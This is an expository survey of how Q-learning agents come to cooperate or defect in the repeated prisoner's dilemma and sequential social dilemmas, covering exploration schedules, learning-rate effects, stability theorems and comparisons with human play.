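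A player that didn't explore was vulnerable to one that did, because the explorer could discover that defection went unpunished while its partner kept repeating whatever had first seemed acceptable. The high rate of cooperation between two non-explorers therefore depended on neither looking for something better.

Sandholm and Crites also tested memoryless learners, which always learned to defect, according to Waltman and Kaymak. Littman and Stone reported a similar result in 2001. But Waltman and Kaymak's own memoryless learners sometimes cooperated, so the earlier result doesn't hold for every setup of the algorithm.

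Other early results were also mixed. Waltman and Kaymak describe an experiment by Stimpson and Goodrich on a generalised prisoner's dilemma, in which Q-learners cooperated only occasionally. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, agents with memory cooperated most of the time, but the game lacked some features of a prisoner's dilemma.

### People in the same game

People playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma can become more cooperative with experience. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, discuss a classic experiment by Rapoport and Chammah in which each participant played the same opponent for 300 rounds without knowing how many rounds there would be. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −10. Cooperation rose from about 30% in the second block of 50 rounds to more than 50% in the last.

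The payoffs made cooperation difficult. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating is the best reply only if γ is at least 9/11, or about 0.82, compared with 2/3 in Sandholm and Crites's game. The computer players also had a thousand times as many rounds of practice as people did.

Erev and Roth explain that simple learning models predict a decline in cooperation instead. They call these models "foresight-free" because the learner ignores the effect of its current choice on later rounds. In one such model, the learner knows what both actions would have earned in each round and updates its estimate for each:

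q ← (1 − w)q + wx,

where x is the action's payoff and w is the weight on the latest round, which earlier research had put at 0.45.

This is the memoryless Q-learning update with w in place of α, except that it updates both actions every round, while a Q-learner updates only the action it took. With Rapoport and Chammah's payoffs, defecting earns 9 more than cooperating whatever the partner does. If both estimates start at 0, defecting is ahead by 4.05 after one round and by about 8.5 after five. The partner's behaviour doesn't affect this gap, so the model cannot learn to favour cooperation, whereas a Q-learner that sees only its own payoffs can overestimate the value of cooperating.

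The model failed in the dilemma, but it predicted human play well in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Erev and Roth report a test with ten randomly chosen games of this kind. The model predicted how a pair would play more accurately than the average behaviour of 16 other pairs did, while a prediction based on equilibrium was only about as useful as observing one other pair. People seem to do something in the repeated dilemma that the model leaves out.

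An experiment by Danieli suggests that people cooperate more when they keep the same partner. She put participants in groups of four and had them play the same game for 300 rounds. Cooperation in the last 50 rounds reached 65% when each person kept the same partner throughout, but only 15% when partners changed at random after every round. The payoffs for each round were identical, but a player in a changing group had only a one-in-three chance of meeting the same person in the next round. If the victim of a defection retaliated in that round, the retaliation would usually hurt someone other than the defector.

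Reciprocity therefore matters to people, who may also try to teach their partners to cooperate. A memory-one Q-learner can learn to reciprocate, but it can't deliberately teach its partner because it doesn't model its partner as a learner.

Erev and Roth also describe how slow learning can reinforce itself. Adding randomness to payoffs slows individual learning even if the average payoffs stay the same. In the repeated dilemma, a player who is slow to learn to cooperate gives its partner less reason to cooperate, which slows the partner's learning too. Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that a small change in the payoffs could alter how fast individuals learned and so have a large effect on how much they cooperated. The same feedback could affect artificial learners, which is one reason to expect small changes in their settings to matter.

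### When cooperation is a course of conduct

In most real dilemmas, no single action amounts to cooperating or defecting. Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma in 2017 to cover such cases. Cooperation and defection in these games are policies, or patterns of behaviour over time, as Morri, Abusitta and colleagues explain in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026). The conflict between individual and joint interest is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma.

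Suppose two boats fish the same lake for a season of 1,000 steps. At each step, a boat can move, wait or cast its net. Casting the net isn't a defection in itself, since even a careful crew has to catch fish, but casting it whenever possible may leave too few fish to breed. We could write one restrained policy and one greedy policy, play every combination for a full season, and record the average catch:

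| | The other is restrained | The other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained** | R = 70 | S = 20 |
| **Greedy** | T = 90 | P = 40 |

These invented numbers have the order T > R > P > S, so choosing between the two policies is a prisoner's dilemma. But the learners have to learn how to steer and fish at the same time as they learn how much to take. They aren't given this table or two ready-made policies to choose between.

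This makes the results harder to interpret, because a crew that catches few fish may be showing restraint or may be bad at finding them. A learned policy may fall somewhere between the two in the table, so the researcher has to decide how to measure restraint and which policies count as restrained. Measuring it by how often a crew casts its nets, for example, would misclassify a crew that cast often but only where fish were plentiful.

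Cooperation may also be harder to learn than defection for reasons unrelated to incentives. If restraint requires the two boats to divide the lake between them, they could fail to coordinate, just as Tan's hunters sometimes chased different prey when they needed to catch one together. In the two-action game, both actions are equally easy to perform, so low cooperation is better evidence about the players' incentives and learning rules.

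The delay between an action and its consequences is another difficulty. A memory-one player in the prisoner's dilemma can face retaliation in the next round. A crew that overfishes may see the effects only hundreds of steps later, after many other actions have also affected the catch. At γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. The same discount factor can therefore make a player patient in the simple game but short-sighted in the longer one.

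Recent evidence still gives little reason to expect ordinary learners to cooperate in social dilemmas on their own. Morri and colleagues tested a method that models how the other player will respond, using the iterated prisoner's dilemma and three other games. They report that agents trained with standard reinforcement learning ended up defecting, but that one agent using their method could induce them to cooperate. The standard agents served as a comparison for the new method, so the result is evidence about the algorithms and settings tested, not proof that every independent learner will defect.

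### How much the settings matter

Later work on the two-action game showed that changing the settings can reverse the result. Waltman and Kaymak ran pairs of memoryless learners for 500,000 rounds with T = 10, R = 9, P = 1 and S = 0, repeating each experiment 50 times. With ε-greedy exploration and a learning rate of 0.05, both players cooperated in the last round of 48 of the 50 runs. That number fell to 30 at a learning rate of 0.2, one at 0.5 and zero at 1.

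The direction of the effect can also change. When Waltman and Kaymak raised P to 2 and used Boltzmann exploration, one of 50 runs ended in cooperation at a learning rate of 0.05, while all 50 did at 0.2. Chance can't explain a difference that large over 50 runs. A researcher who tested only one learning rate could have reported, with apparently strong evidence, that these learners almost always cooperate or that they almost never do.

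Similar reversals occur in larger populations. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) covers learners on a grid, each playing with its neighbours. A higher learning rate reduced cooperation when neighbourhoods were small and increased it when they were large. The proposed explanation is that learners with few neighbours visit each state often and benefit from keeping old experience, while learners with many neighbours visit each state rarely and need to learn quickly from each visit. Cooperation was negligible at every neighbourhood size when γ was 0.7 or less.

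A lower discount factor doesn't always reduce cooperation, however. Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied pairs of memory-one learners using Q-learning and SARSA, which updates from the value of the action the learner actually takes next. They found that a high learning rate and a low discount factor, with suitable exploration, helped the players cooperate. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = −2 and S = −3. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat for any γ above 1/7, so a player can be much less patient than in Sandholm and Crites's game and still have good reason to cooperate.

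Exploration also makes results hard to compare. In *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), two learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to cooperate under different exploration schedules, but took longer under one of them. According to the paper's discussion, an agent might learn to cooperate only after "many lifetimes in prison". A shorter experiment could have found no cooperation.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cooperation fell steadily as exploration became stronger. This held across network sizes, discount factors and other settings, with results averaged over 30 random seeds. Sandholm and Crites had found that longer exploration helped, but their players eventually stopped exploring under either schedule. The players in the 2026 experiments also shared a single policy, so the results don't apply directly to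 separate learners.

When a run counts as "finished" also depends on the exploration schedule. Waltman and Kaymak's Boltzmann temperature was 10 × 0.999994ᵗ after t rounds. After 300,000 rounds, the length of Sandholm and Crites's games, it would still be about 1.65. A learner whose two Q-values differed by 1 would then choose the worse action about 35% of the time, compared with about 12% after 500,000 rounds. The cooperation rate in the last round therefore reflects some remaining exploration as well as what the players have learned.

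A single reliable case of cooperation in a simulation is enough to show that independent learners don't always defect, and changing one setting while holding the others fixed can show that that setting affects the outcome. But the percentage of runs that end in cooperation is specific to the payoffs, starting values, learning rate, exploration schedule and stopping time used. Averaging these percentages across papers wouldn't give the probability that two Q-learners will cooperate, because researchers choose the settings rather than sampling them from a natural population.

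A more useful aim is to find the boundary between cooperation and defection. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) reports that when memory-one Q-learners had a strong enough incentive to cooperate, cooperative strategies rose sharply near a critical value of the game's parameters. Its author knew of no theory that explained when such learners would cooperate, and used simulations to look for quantities that might predict cooperation.

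*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) looks for points where the learners' expected updates leave their Q-values unchanged. One difficulty is that the players' current strategies aren't enough to predict what they will do next. Two players may both prefer to cooperate after mutual cooperation, but one whose Q-values for the two actions differ by 0.01 could switch after one bad round, while one whose Q-values differ by 1 might need many. Predicting the outcome therefore requires tracking the Q-values as well as the actions, which is easiest when each player has only two Q-values.

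## Can learners without memory end up cooperating?

A simple best-response argument suggests that learners without memory can't end up cooperating. Once two such learners stop changing, each faces a fixed environment and should have found its best reply to the other. Since neither can punish the other for defecting, the only pair of best replies is mutual defection.

Waltman and Kaymak, who trace this reasoning to Bowling and Veloso, showed that its conclusion is false. A learner in a fixed environment finds the best action only if it keeps trying both actions against the same behaviour, a condition the reasoning leaves out. A learner whose partner now always cooperates may still underestimate the reward for defecting because it formed its estimate when the partner was defecting too. One defection would reveal the mistake, but experimenters usually make their learners explore less and less,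 so the mistake can last. When the learner does defect, its partner's estimates change as well, so the environment does not stay fixed.

### One defection against two cooperations

To prove this, Waltman and Kaymak made two simplifying assumptions besides the lack of memory. They set the learning rate α to 1, so an action's Q-value is the last payoff it earned. They also assumed that the learners almost never explore. The learners use Boltzmann exploration with a constant temperature τ, and the theorem applies in the limit as τ approaches zero.

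Under these assumptions, a learner's estimate for cooperating is always R or S, and its estimate for defecting is always T or P. Together with the actions just played, this gives 16 possible states for the pair. The next state depends only on the current one, so the pair forms a Markov chain, and the transition probabilities determine its long-run behaviour. As τ approaches zero, the pair spends almost all its time in two of the 16 states. In both, each learner values defecting at P. In one, both cooperate and value cooperating at R, while in the other, both defect and value cooperating at S. The pair stays in either state until one of them experiments.

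One player trying defection once is enough to end cooperation. The table shows what happens after player A does this against player B, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's estimates (cooperate, defect) | B's estimates (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 1 | Defect (experiment) | Cooperate | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
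| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 1 | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

A's gain lasts one round. B has just earned 0 by cooperating, so it defects, and A's estimate for defecting falls back to 1. A then returns to cooperating, but B keeps defecting, so A earns 0 and switches to defecting, as B did two rounds earlier. If both players had tried defecting in round 1, each would have earned 1, which was already its estimate for defecting, and both would have gone back to cooperating.

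Mutual defection is harder to leave than mutual cooperation, because a single exploratory defection ends cooperation, but both learners must try cooperating in the same round to start it. If A alone tries cooperating, it earns 0, which matches its estimate, and B's estimate for defecting rises to 5 for one round before returning to 1. If both try cooperating in the same round, each earns 3, and both then have a higher estimate for cooperating than for defecting.

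This seems to favour defection, and it would if all experiments were equally likely. Under Boltzmann exploration they aren't. When τ is small, a learner takes the worse-looking action with a probability of about exp(−gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between its two Q-values. In the cooperative state the gap is R − P, and either player can be the one to defect, so the chance of leaving in a given round is about

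2 exp(−(R − P)/τ).

In mutual defection the gap is P − S, and both players have to cooperate at once, so the chance of leaving is about

exp(−(P − S)/τ) × exp(−(P − S)/τ) = exp(−2(P − S)/τ).

As τ shrinks, the probability with the larger exponent becomes negligible compared with the other, so the pair ends up in the state that is harder to leave. The two learners cooperate if R − P > 2(P − S) and defect if R − P < 2(P − S).

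With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 2, so neither clause applies. The exponentials cancel, but the factor of 2 remains because either player can end cooperation, so the pair spends one third of its time cooperating and the rest defecting. At τ = 0.2, a spell of cooperation lasts about 11,000 rounds on average and a spell of defection about 22,000.

The result is much clearer with T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. R − P is 1.6 and 2(P − S) is 0.4, so the learners cooperate. At τ = 0.05, they leave mutual defection after about 3,100 rounds on average, and leave cooperation after about 40 trillion. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting gains a player 0.2 a round whatever the other player does. But cooperating alone reduces a learner's reward so little that the learners often try it, and the reward for mutual defection is so far below the reward for mutual cooperation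 that a cooperating learner's estimate of the value of defecting is very low.

The temptation T doesn't appear in the condition. A learner that earns T keeps it as its estimate of defection's value for only one round, since its partner then defects too.

### When every experiment is equally likely

An ε-greedy learner experiments at the same rate no matter how bad the other action looks. In Waltman and Kaymak's version, it departs from its preferred action with probability ε/2. The chance of leaving cooperation is then about ε a round, compared with ε²/4 for defection. At ε = 0.01, cooperation lasts about 100 rounds and defection about 40,000. The difference grows as ε shrinks, so Waltman and Kaymak's second theorem gives mutual defection for all prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

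The two theorems differ only in the exploration rule. Boltzmann learners can cooperate because they are least likely to try the action with the lowest estimated value. In the cooperative state, that action is defection, whose estimate is also the most out of date.

Waltman and Kaymak then relaxed their assumptions in simulations in which exploration started high and gradually declined. With a learning rate of 1, the results followed the theorems closely. They set T = 10 and S = 0 and ran 50 games for each of four combinations of R and P. With Boltzmann exploration, the theorem gives cooperation when R = 9 and P is 1 or 2, and both players cooperated in the last round of 50 and 49 games, respectively. At R = 6 and P = 2, where the two sides of the theorem's condition are equal, both players cooperated in the last round of 10 games. At R = 6 and P = 3, where the theorem gives defection, they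 did so in none. With ε-greedy exploration, none of the 200 games ended in cooperation.

Lower learning rates made cooperation rarer among Boltzmann learners and more common among ε-greedy learners. Two later lines of work explain these changes.

### Slower learning with Boltzmann exploration

Dolgopolov (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, extended the analysis to every learning rate. He looked for the stochastically stable states, those in which the pair still spends a positive share of its time as experiments become vanishingly rare. Only the same two states as before can be stochastically stable.

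With α below 1, one joint cooperation may not be enough to make cooperating look better than defecting. The estimate starts at S, and after n joint cooperations it stands at

q(n) = R − (1 − α)ⁿ(R − S).

Until it reaches P, both learners must keep experimenting against their own estimates. Each joint experiment has a "cost" of 2(P − q(n)), the sum of the two gaps that the players have to overcome, and a higher cost means a lower probability. A lone cooperation, which is always more likely than a joint one, would lower the estimate again. So the joint cooperations have to follow one another without such a setback, and their costs add up. The pair ends up cooperating if

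2(P − q(0)) + 2(P − q(1)) + … < R − P,

where the sum continues for as long as q(n) is below P. At α = 1 only the first term remains, and since q(0) = S, this is Waltman and Kaymak's condition.

When α is low, a learner may also have to experiment with defecting several times before it stops cooperating, but here only the first experiment matters. It raises the learner's estimate for defecting, and the estimate stays raised while the learner cooperates, so the next experiment is far more likely than the first.

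Waltman and Kaymak's Boltzmann simulations are a good check on this formula. Each cell below gives a threshold calculated from Dolgopolov's condition, followed by the number of games out of 50 that ended in cooperation. The condition predicts cooperation when R − P is above the threshold.

| Payoffs (T = 10, S = 0) | R − P | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 9, P = 1 | 8 | 3.3; 48 games | 2; 50 games | 2; 50 games | 2; 50 games |
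| R = 9, P = 2 | 7 | 11.4; 1 game | 4.4; 50 games | 4; 49 games | 4; 49 games |
| R = 6, P = 2 | 4 | 16.8; 0 games | 5.6; 0 games | 4; 9 games | 4; 10 games |
| R = 6, P = 3 | 3 | 39.0; 0 games | 11.4; 0 games | 6; 0 games | 6; 0 games |

The formula sorts all 16 cases correctly, including two ties in which about a fifth of the games ended in cooperation. It also explains the abrupt change in the second row, from one cooperative game to 50. A pair of defectors needs five rounds of joint cooperation to switch to cooperating at α = 0.05, but only two at α = 0.2.

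The same calculation may explain why Sandholm and Crites's memoryless learners always defected. Their payoffs were proportional to 5, 3, 1 and 0, and their usual learning rate was 0.2. With payoffs of exactly 5, 3, 1 and 0, the calculation puts the difficulty of reaching cooperation at 2.8, which is higher than R − P, which is 2. The calculation doesn't match their experiments exactly, because Dolgopolov's learners give no weight to future rewards, while Sandholm and Crites usually set the discount factor γ to 0.95.

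For any given payoffs, a low enough learning rate leads to defection. With payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, the pair cooperates at α = 0.02, where the cost is 1.35 and R − P is 1.6, but not at α = 0.01, where the cost is 2.5. One slow learner prevents cooperation even if the other learns fast. Dolgopolov concludes that a designer choosing the settings in advance would never do badly with α = 1, which means keeping only the latest payoff for each action. That setting would be a very poor choice for a single learner facing noisy rewards.

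Dolgopolov also compares his condition with the textbook one for the repeated game, under which cooperation is possible if γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). That threshold does not depend on the sucker's payoff S, because players who expect to cooperate never receive it. The condition for memoryless learners does not depend on T, but it depends heavily on S, which determines how reluctant a defector is to try cooperating. A change in S alone could therefore move these learners from defection to cooperation without affecting whether players who use grim trigger can sustain cooperation.

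Dolgopolov confirmed that ε-greedy learners defect in the limit at every learning rate. Yet 48 of the 50 ε-greedy games that Waltman and Kaymak ran with R = 9, P = 1 and α = 0.05 ended in cooperation.

### Play that never settles

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied ε-greedy learners that explore at a constant rate. Each of two players has two dollars and can keep them or put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. This gives T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. At g = 1.8, the payoffs are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8.

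In their simulations, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the learners settled on mutual defection only for low values of g. At higher values they cooperated most of the time, but occasionally both defected for a short while before cooperating again.

To find out why, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced each random update with its average. If updates are small and frequent, chance largely evens out, and the Q-values follow a smooth path that differential equations can describe. Suppose the two learners start with the same Q-values and both prefer cooperating. Each then cooperates with probability 1 − ε/2, and its Q-values change at the rates

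dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) [ r(C) + γQ(C) − Q(C) ],

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) [ r(D) + γQ(C) − Q(D) ].

Here r(C) = (1 − ε/2)R + (ε/2)S is the average payoff for cooperating with a partner who mostly cooperates, and r(D) = (1 − ε/2)T + (ε/2)P is the average payoff for defecting against such a partner. The brackets are multiplied by 1 − ε/2 and ε/2 because a learner updates an action's estimate only when it takes that action.

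If the Q-values are to stay where they are, both brackets must be zero. Subtracting one from the other gives

Q(D) − Q(C) = r(D) − r(C) = (1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S).

Both T − R and P − S are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so defecting would have the higher estimate, which contradicts the assumption that both learners prefer cooperating. Cooperation therefore cannot rank above defection at a resting point, for any payoffs and any ε. If both learners prefer defecting, the same calculation also gives defection the higher estimate, which is consistent with that preference. Mutual defection is therefore a resting point, and the best-response argument is right to that extent.

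It leaves out what can happen where the two estimates are equal. On one side of this boundary both learners cooperate, and their occasional defections earn T, which slowly raises the estimate for defecting towards the estimate for cooperating. On the other side both defect and earn P, which lowers the estimate for defecting again. If the Q-values move towards the boundary from both sides, they stay on it and slide along it until the two movements cancel. Banchio and Mantegazza call this extra resting point a pseudo-steady state.

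With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the balance point is where both Q-values are about 35.1, close to the 36 that permanent mutual cooperation would be worth and well above the 20 for permanent mutual defection. While the learners prefer to cooperate, the Q-value of defecting gains about 0.0094α a round on that of cooperating. While they prefer to defect, it loses about 1.27α a round, or 134 times as much. The two movements therefore cancel when the learners prefer to cooperate about 99% of the time.

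This resting point exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The limit on the exploration rate is about 18% at g = 1.2 and 67% at g = 1.8. The usual rate of 10% or less therefore doesn't rule out cooperation unless g is close to 1. Even below the limit, some starting values lead to the cooperative resting point and others to mutual defection.

Simulated learners move in jumps, so they circle around this point without settling on it. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, are both cooperating. Alice occasionally defects and earns 3.8, and after many such trials her estimate for defecting overtakes her estimate for cooperating, so she starts to defect regularly. Bob now earns 1.8 by cooperating, so he soon defects as well, and both earn 2. Their estimates for defecting fall quickly because they update them in almost every round. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change because they rarely cooperate,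 so these still reflect the earlier rounds when the other player cooperated too. Before long, cooperating looks better to both of them, and they return to it at nearly the same time. Neither cooperates alone for long enough to learn how little it earns against a defector.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The two learners experiment independently, but each one's payoffs depend on what both do, so their estimates rise and fall together. This coupling is a lasting form of the error that arises when a learner measures its two actions at different times, and it probably also explains the 48 cooperative games with ε-greedy exploration. With payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, a learner that values defecting at 1 has to defect against a cooperating partner about 43 times before it prefers defecting if α = 0.05, but only once if α = 1.

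Banchio and Mantegazza prove that cooperation disappears when both estimates update at the same speed, as expected if uneven updating causes it. In any game with a dominant action, a learner whose estimates all update equally fast learns to prefer that action, provided its opponents keep trying all of theirs. One way to equalize the speeds is to tell the learner after each round what the other action would have earned. So two memoryless learners that each see only their own rewards may cooperate because they lack this information, and giving it to them would lead both to defect.

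The proof of the cooperative resting point assumes that Alice and Bob start with identical Q-values. When they don't, the equations can produce chaotic paths. Banchio and Mantegazza found in simulations, but did not prove, that these paths stay near a similar point and that the share of time spent cooperating remains close to the value given by the formula.

### If the learners play for long enough

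Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that for ε-greedy learners this kind of cooperation is always temporary. They study a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, with any learning rate and any discount factor below 1. If neither player explores, the pair always ends up repeating one outcome forever, which may be mutual cooperation. With even a little exploration, the only stochastically stable state is one in which both players defect and each accurately estimates what cooperating alone would earn. The pair can leave that state only if both players explore at the same time, but they can reach it from any other state through a series of explorations by one player at a time.

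Xu and Zhao's *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* describes a different limit from Banchio and Mantegazza's result, which it seems to contradict. Xu and Zhao fix the learning rate and let exploration become rare, while Banchio and Mantegazza fix the exploration rate and let learning become slow. *Learned Collusion* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that memoryless Q-values can't sustain collusion once experimentation vanishes but may do so while it continues.

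Since real learners have both a positive learning rate and a positive exploration rate, Xu and Zhao tested which limit describes them better. They simulated Banchio and Mantegazza's game and measured how often learners preferred cooperating in the last fifth of each run. The continuous-time theory matched the simulations well at the original settings but less well at others. The theory predicts more cooperation with less exploration. When Xu and Zhao reduced ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 and lengthened the games to a billion rounds, cooperation appeared only for g of about 1.6 or more, whereas the theory predicts a threshold near 1. A smaller learning rate should have brought the simulations closer to the theory, but when they cut α from 0.05 to 0.005 at the lower exploration rate, the threshold rose to about 1.8.

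They attribute this to the averaging. Two learners that start with equal Q-values and always receive the average update stay equal forever, but real learners experiment at different times, so their Q-values diverge. Suppose Bob has hardly ever tried defecting and rates it very low. When Alice starts to defect, he keeps cooperating until his estimate for cooperating is just as low. His estimate then no longer reflects the rewards he used to get from cooperating, so he doesn't return to it when she does. Alice, now cooperating alone, soon learns to rate it low too. The two learners can stay nearly equal for a long time, but once they diverge and fall into mutual defection, it is difficult for them to escape.

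Xu and Zhao approximate the process by a random walk towards the defecting state, in which each experiment moves the pair one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, or not at all. As in Whitehead's search problem, the time needed to reach that state depends almost entirely on which probability is larger. For a walk of 50 steps, the standard formula gives about 480 experiments if p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, and about 19 billion if we swap the two.

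An experiment can move the pair backwards because the Q-learning update adds γ times the learner's highest Q-value to the action's reward, which can make a bad action look better. Suppose γ is 0.99, the highest Q-value is 300, and the learner tries an action with a Q-value of 250. Even if the reward is only 1.8, the update raises that action's Q-value towards 298.8. In the prisoner's dilemma this matters most when g is high, because the gain from defecting is then so small that the learners can barely distinguish good experiments from bad ones. Patient learners also tend to take much longer than impatient ones to reach mutual defection.

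Xu and Zhao's learners ended in mutual defection even in some cases very unfavourable to it, such as α = 0.005 and g = 1.87, where defecting on a cooperator earns 3.87 and cooperating with one earns 3.74.

This does not overturn the result for Boltzmann exploration. Xu and Zhao's theorem requires the probability of each experiment to be roughly proportional to ε, and they exclude Boltzmann learners because such learners avoid the experiments that would end cooperation. Two memoryless learners can therefore cooperate in the very long run, but only if their exploration rule makes them avoid the action whose value they have misjudged.

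### Is this cooperation?

Judged by payoffs, learners without memory can cooperate. A pair that earns R 99% of the time does almost as well as a pair that plays tit-for-tat. Banchio and Mantegazza call this behavior a form of collusion because, from outside, a market with such learners would look just like one in which firms occasionally punish each other. Whether regulators should accept that description for pricing algorithms depends partly on whether cooperation has to involve a strategy that makes defection unprofitable.

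Memoryless learners have no such strategy. Their policy is a preferred action plus some experimentation, with no threat of punishment. Something like retaliation still occurs, because a learner that loses by cooperating switches to defection, which wipes out its partner's gain. Without that reaction, cooperation would collapse. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), a Q-learner that keeps exploring will detect and exploit a partner who cooperates unconditionally. But the reaction is only a by-product of revising an estimate, so its speed depends on the learning rate. At α = 1 the learner defects in the next round, almost as in grim trigger, while at lower rates it can react far too late to deter its partner.

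An opponent who understood this could take advantage of it. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a learner with α = 0.05 and γ = 0 has stopped experimenting and values defecting at 1. The opponent repeats a cycle of five rounds, cooperating in the first and fourth and defecting in the others. The learner's estimate for cooperating drops to about 1.2 but never below 1.1, so it keeps cooperating. It earns an average of 1.2 a round, and the opponent earns 4.2. If the learner experimented, it would learn that defecting earns 2.6 against this opponent, and the exploitation would end.

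Two memoryless learners don't exploit each other in this way because neither can plan a sequence of moves. Their cooperation lasts because both lack the same information, and either player would have a reason to stop cooperating if it were better informed. With one round of memory, a learner can base its next action on its partner's last one. Bertrand and colleagues show that strategies such as Pavlov can then be equilibria of the repeated game for some payoffs and discount factors.

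## How can a Q-learner that plays a copy of itself learn to cooperate?

A memory-one learner can learn a strategy that punishes defection, but the strategy is stable only if the action it prescribes in each of the four states is the best reply to a partner who uses the same strategy. If either player could earn more by acting differently in some state, that player will tend to discover this through Q-learning and change its strategy. A strategy that meets the condition is a fixed point of learning, because further updates leave its choices unchanged.

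### Three fixed points

A deterministic memory-one strategy picks one of two actions in each of four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such strategies. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, tested them all. For each strategy, they assumed that both players used it, calculated the eight resulting Q-values, and checked whether the prescribed action had the higher value in every state. Only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov pass over a range of discount factors γ. Always defect passes at any γ, and grim trigger passes when γ is above (T − R)/(T − P).

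Always cooperating fails because defecting earns T instead of R and the partner never responds. Tit-for-tat also fails. A tit-for-tat partner copies the learner's last action, so if the learner has just cooperated, the partner will cooperate next, whatever the partner did last. The learner therefore has the same prospects after "both cooperated" as after "cooperated, other defected", and the same action must be best in both states. But tit-for-tat cooperates in the first and defects in the second, so at least one of these choices is a mistake unless the two actions are worth exactly the same. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, the mistake is to retaliate, because that starts a series of alternating defections worth about 26.3, while forgiving the partner leads to steady cooperation worth 30.

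Pavlov's condition takes only two rounds to work out. Suppose both players use Pavlov and have just cooperated. If one of them defects, it earns T. Their last actions now differ, so both defect in the next round and earn P, and after that both cooperate again. From the third round on, the defector is where it would have been anyway. Cooperating is therefore better if

R + γR > T + γP,

which gives

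γ > (T − R) / (R − P).

The same comparison applies after a mutual defection, since a Pavlov partner then cooperates too. After the players choose different actions, the partner will defect, so defecting earns more immediately and restores cooperation a round sooner.

The threshold is below 1 only if T + P < 2R. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is exactly 1, so no discount factor is high enough. In that game at γ = 0.9, defecting once against Pavlov is worth 30.2 and cooperating is worth 30. Bertrand and colleagues state the condition correctly in their proposition on Pavlov, but a later line in their paper gives the threshold's numerator as T − P. That must be a misprint, because the threshold would then always exceed 1.

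Pavlov players recover quickly from accidental defections, which matters a great deal when they explore. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, regard only Pavlov as robustly cooperative. Suppose each player departs from its strategy in 5% of rounds. Two grim-trigger players leave mutual cooperation with probability 9.75% a round, and return to it only when both cooperate by accident, with probability 0.25%. In the long run, both cooperate in just 2.5% of rounds, compared with about 82% for two Pavlov players.

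### From defection to cooperation in 23 rounds

Bertrand and colleagues prove that a learner in shared-table self-play can move from always defecting to Pavlov if it starts with suitable Q-values, even though always defecting is a fixed point. Their main example has T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, with γ = 0.6. The Pavlov threshold for γ in this game is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, so the players are easily patient enough. At the start, both players have just defected and prefer to defect in every state, and neither explores.

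On the way to cooperation, the learner passes through a strategy that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after everything else. In this example, the learning rate is 0.1. The estimates for play after mutual defection start at 6.8 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, and those for play after mutual cooperation start at 7.5 for defecting and 7 for cooperating. The updates produce the following path.

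| Rounds | What both players do | Estimates that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | Defect every time | Defecting after mutual defection falls from 6.80 to 5.98 |
| 16–23 | Cooperate and defect in alternate rounds (lose-shift) | Cooperating after mutual defection rises from 6.00 to 6.67; defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7.50 to 6.94 |
| 24 onwards | Cooperate every time (Pavlov) | Cooperating after mutual cooperation rises from 7.00 towards 9 |

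In the first 15 rounds, the learner keeps earning 2, and its estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, the value of defecting forever. Once the estimate drops below 6, cooperating looks better, so both players cooperate in round 16. They have now reached a state in which they still prefer to defect, so they defect in round 17, which takes them back to the state in which they cooperate. While they alternate, the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards

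(P + γR) / (1 − γ²) = (2 + 2.16) / 0.64 = 6.5.

It drops below 7 on the way, and from then on the players follow each round of cooperation with another. Each further round raises the estimate for cooperating, so they have no reason to change again.

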